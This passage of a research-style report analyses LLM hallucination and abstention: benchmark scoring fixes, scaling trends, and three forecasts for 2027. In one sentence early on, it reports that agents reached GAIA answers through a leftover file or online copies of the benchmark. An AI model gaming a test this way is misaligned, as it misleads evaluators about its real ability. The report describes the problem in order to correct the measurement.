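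Changes to tests and scoring can look like changes in models, as with AA-Omniscience's switch to version 1.1. The Princeton team corrected its formula for outcome consistency, which had scored any task with mixed results 0. Under the corrected formula, $(2p-1)^2$ for a success rate of $p$, an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file left in their working directory or through copies of the benchmark online, and it closed these routes. On τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors. An agent that solves such a task and says so looks overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved measured calibration.

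Developers of leading models rarely publish model sizes, so trend lines for these models usually use release date instead. A newer model may differ from its predecessor in size, data, post-training and reasoning effort, and a trend line based on dates can't show which of these changes would have to continue for the trend to continue.

Where model sizes are public, there are often only two or three models per family, and three unrelated numbers will rise with model size one time in six by chance. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used an internal signal to choose which questions a model should decline. Compared with no selection, this reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by 7%, 25% and 28% in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and by 17%, 24% and 26% in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. But the signal got steadily better at detecting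 hallucinations only in Llama, and in Qwen3 it was worst in the largest model. Accuracy may explain some of the difference between the reductions in area and the detection results, because even a perfect ranking can reduce the area by only 40% when a model answers 20% of questions correctly, compared with 69% when it answers half correctly.

### Three forecasts for 2027

**Abstention stays flat.** In this forecast, models keep learning facts but still guess about as often when they don't know the answer, so they make fewer errors only because they know more. It assumes that accuracy keeps rising and that developers have no strong reason to make models more cautious. The net-score leaders on AA-Omniscience fit this forecast well, with a hallucination rate of about 49% in November 2025 and 57% a year later. So do the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 families, in which larger models were no more likely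 to abstain. If a model reached 90% accuracy on AA-Omniscience with a hallucination rate of 57%, about 6% of its answers would be wrong. The best evidence for this forecast in 2027 would be new models from several developers that still guess as often as their predecessors on questions neither answers correctly.

**Abstention improves in steps.** In this forecast, the hallucination rate depends mainly on whether a developer trains for abstention, so it can fall suddenly and also rise again. The clearest example is Google's rate, which fell from 88% to 50% in three months with almost no change in accuracy. OpenAI's rates have moved in both directions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training brought a model with 4 billion parameters to calibration comparable to that of frontier models, using far less computation than raising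 accuracy would. The forecast assumes that developers will give up some correct answers for the sake of caution, and that the training carries over to unfamiliar questions, which it often hasn't. Drops of 20 points or more in the hallucination rate between versions of similar accuracy would support this forecast, especially if the rates of a developer's small and large models fell together while its competitors' rates did not.

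**Confidence improves with size, and abstention follows.** Larger models would get better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct, and their decisions to abstain would gradually improve too. Probes that read truth from internal activations improve steadily with size, and some families of reasoning and vision models rank better as they grow. The agent results on GAIA count against this forecast, as do the families in which AUROC hardly moved. The forecast also requires models to act on their confidence, which they have often failed to do even when a prompt states the penalty for an error. Evidence for it in 2027 would be that, in several model families, larger models had a higher AUROC on the same questions and also declined more of the questions they would have got wrong. Each family would need a single training recipe and at least four or five published sizes.

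A sudden fall in the hallucination rate could come from better ranking of right answers above wrong ones or from a stricter confidence threshold for answering. To tell which, testers could make the older and newer models answer every question and state their confidence, then repeat the test with abstention allowed. If only the threshold has changed, both models will have the same AUROC in the first run, and the newer model will withhold right answers in the second run at the rate that AUROC predicts.

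On the evidence up to December 2026, leading models' abstention on factual questions will most likely improve in steps, as it already has at two companies. For agents, the flat forecast seems safer for now. Nobody has yet shown a comparable jump in how well agents recognise their own failures on open-ended tasks, and the main study of their reliability didn't let them decline.
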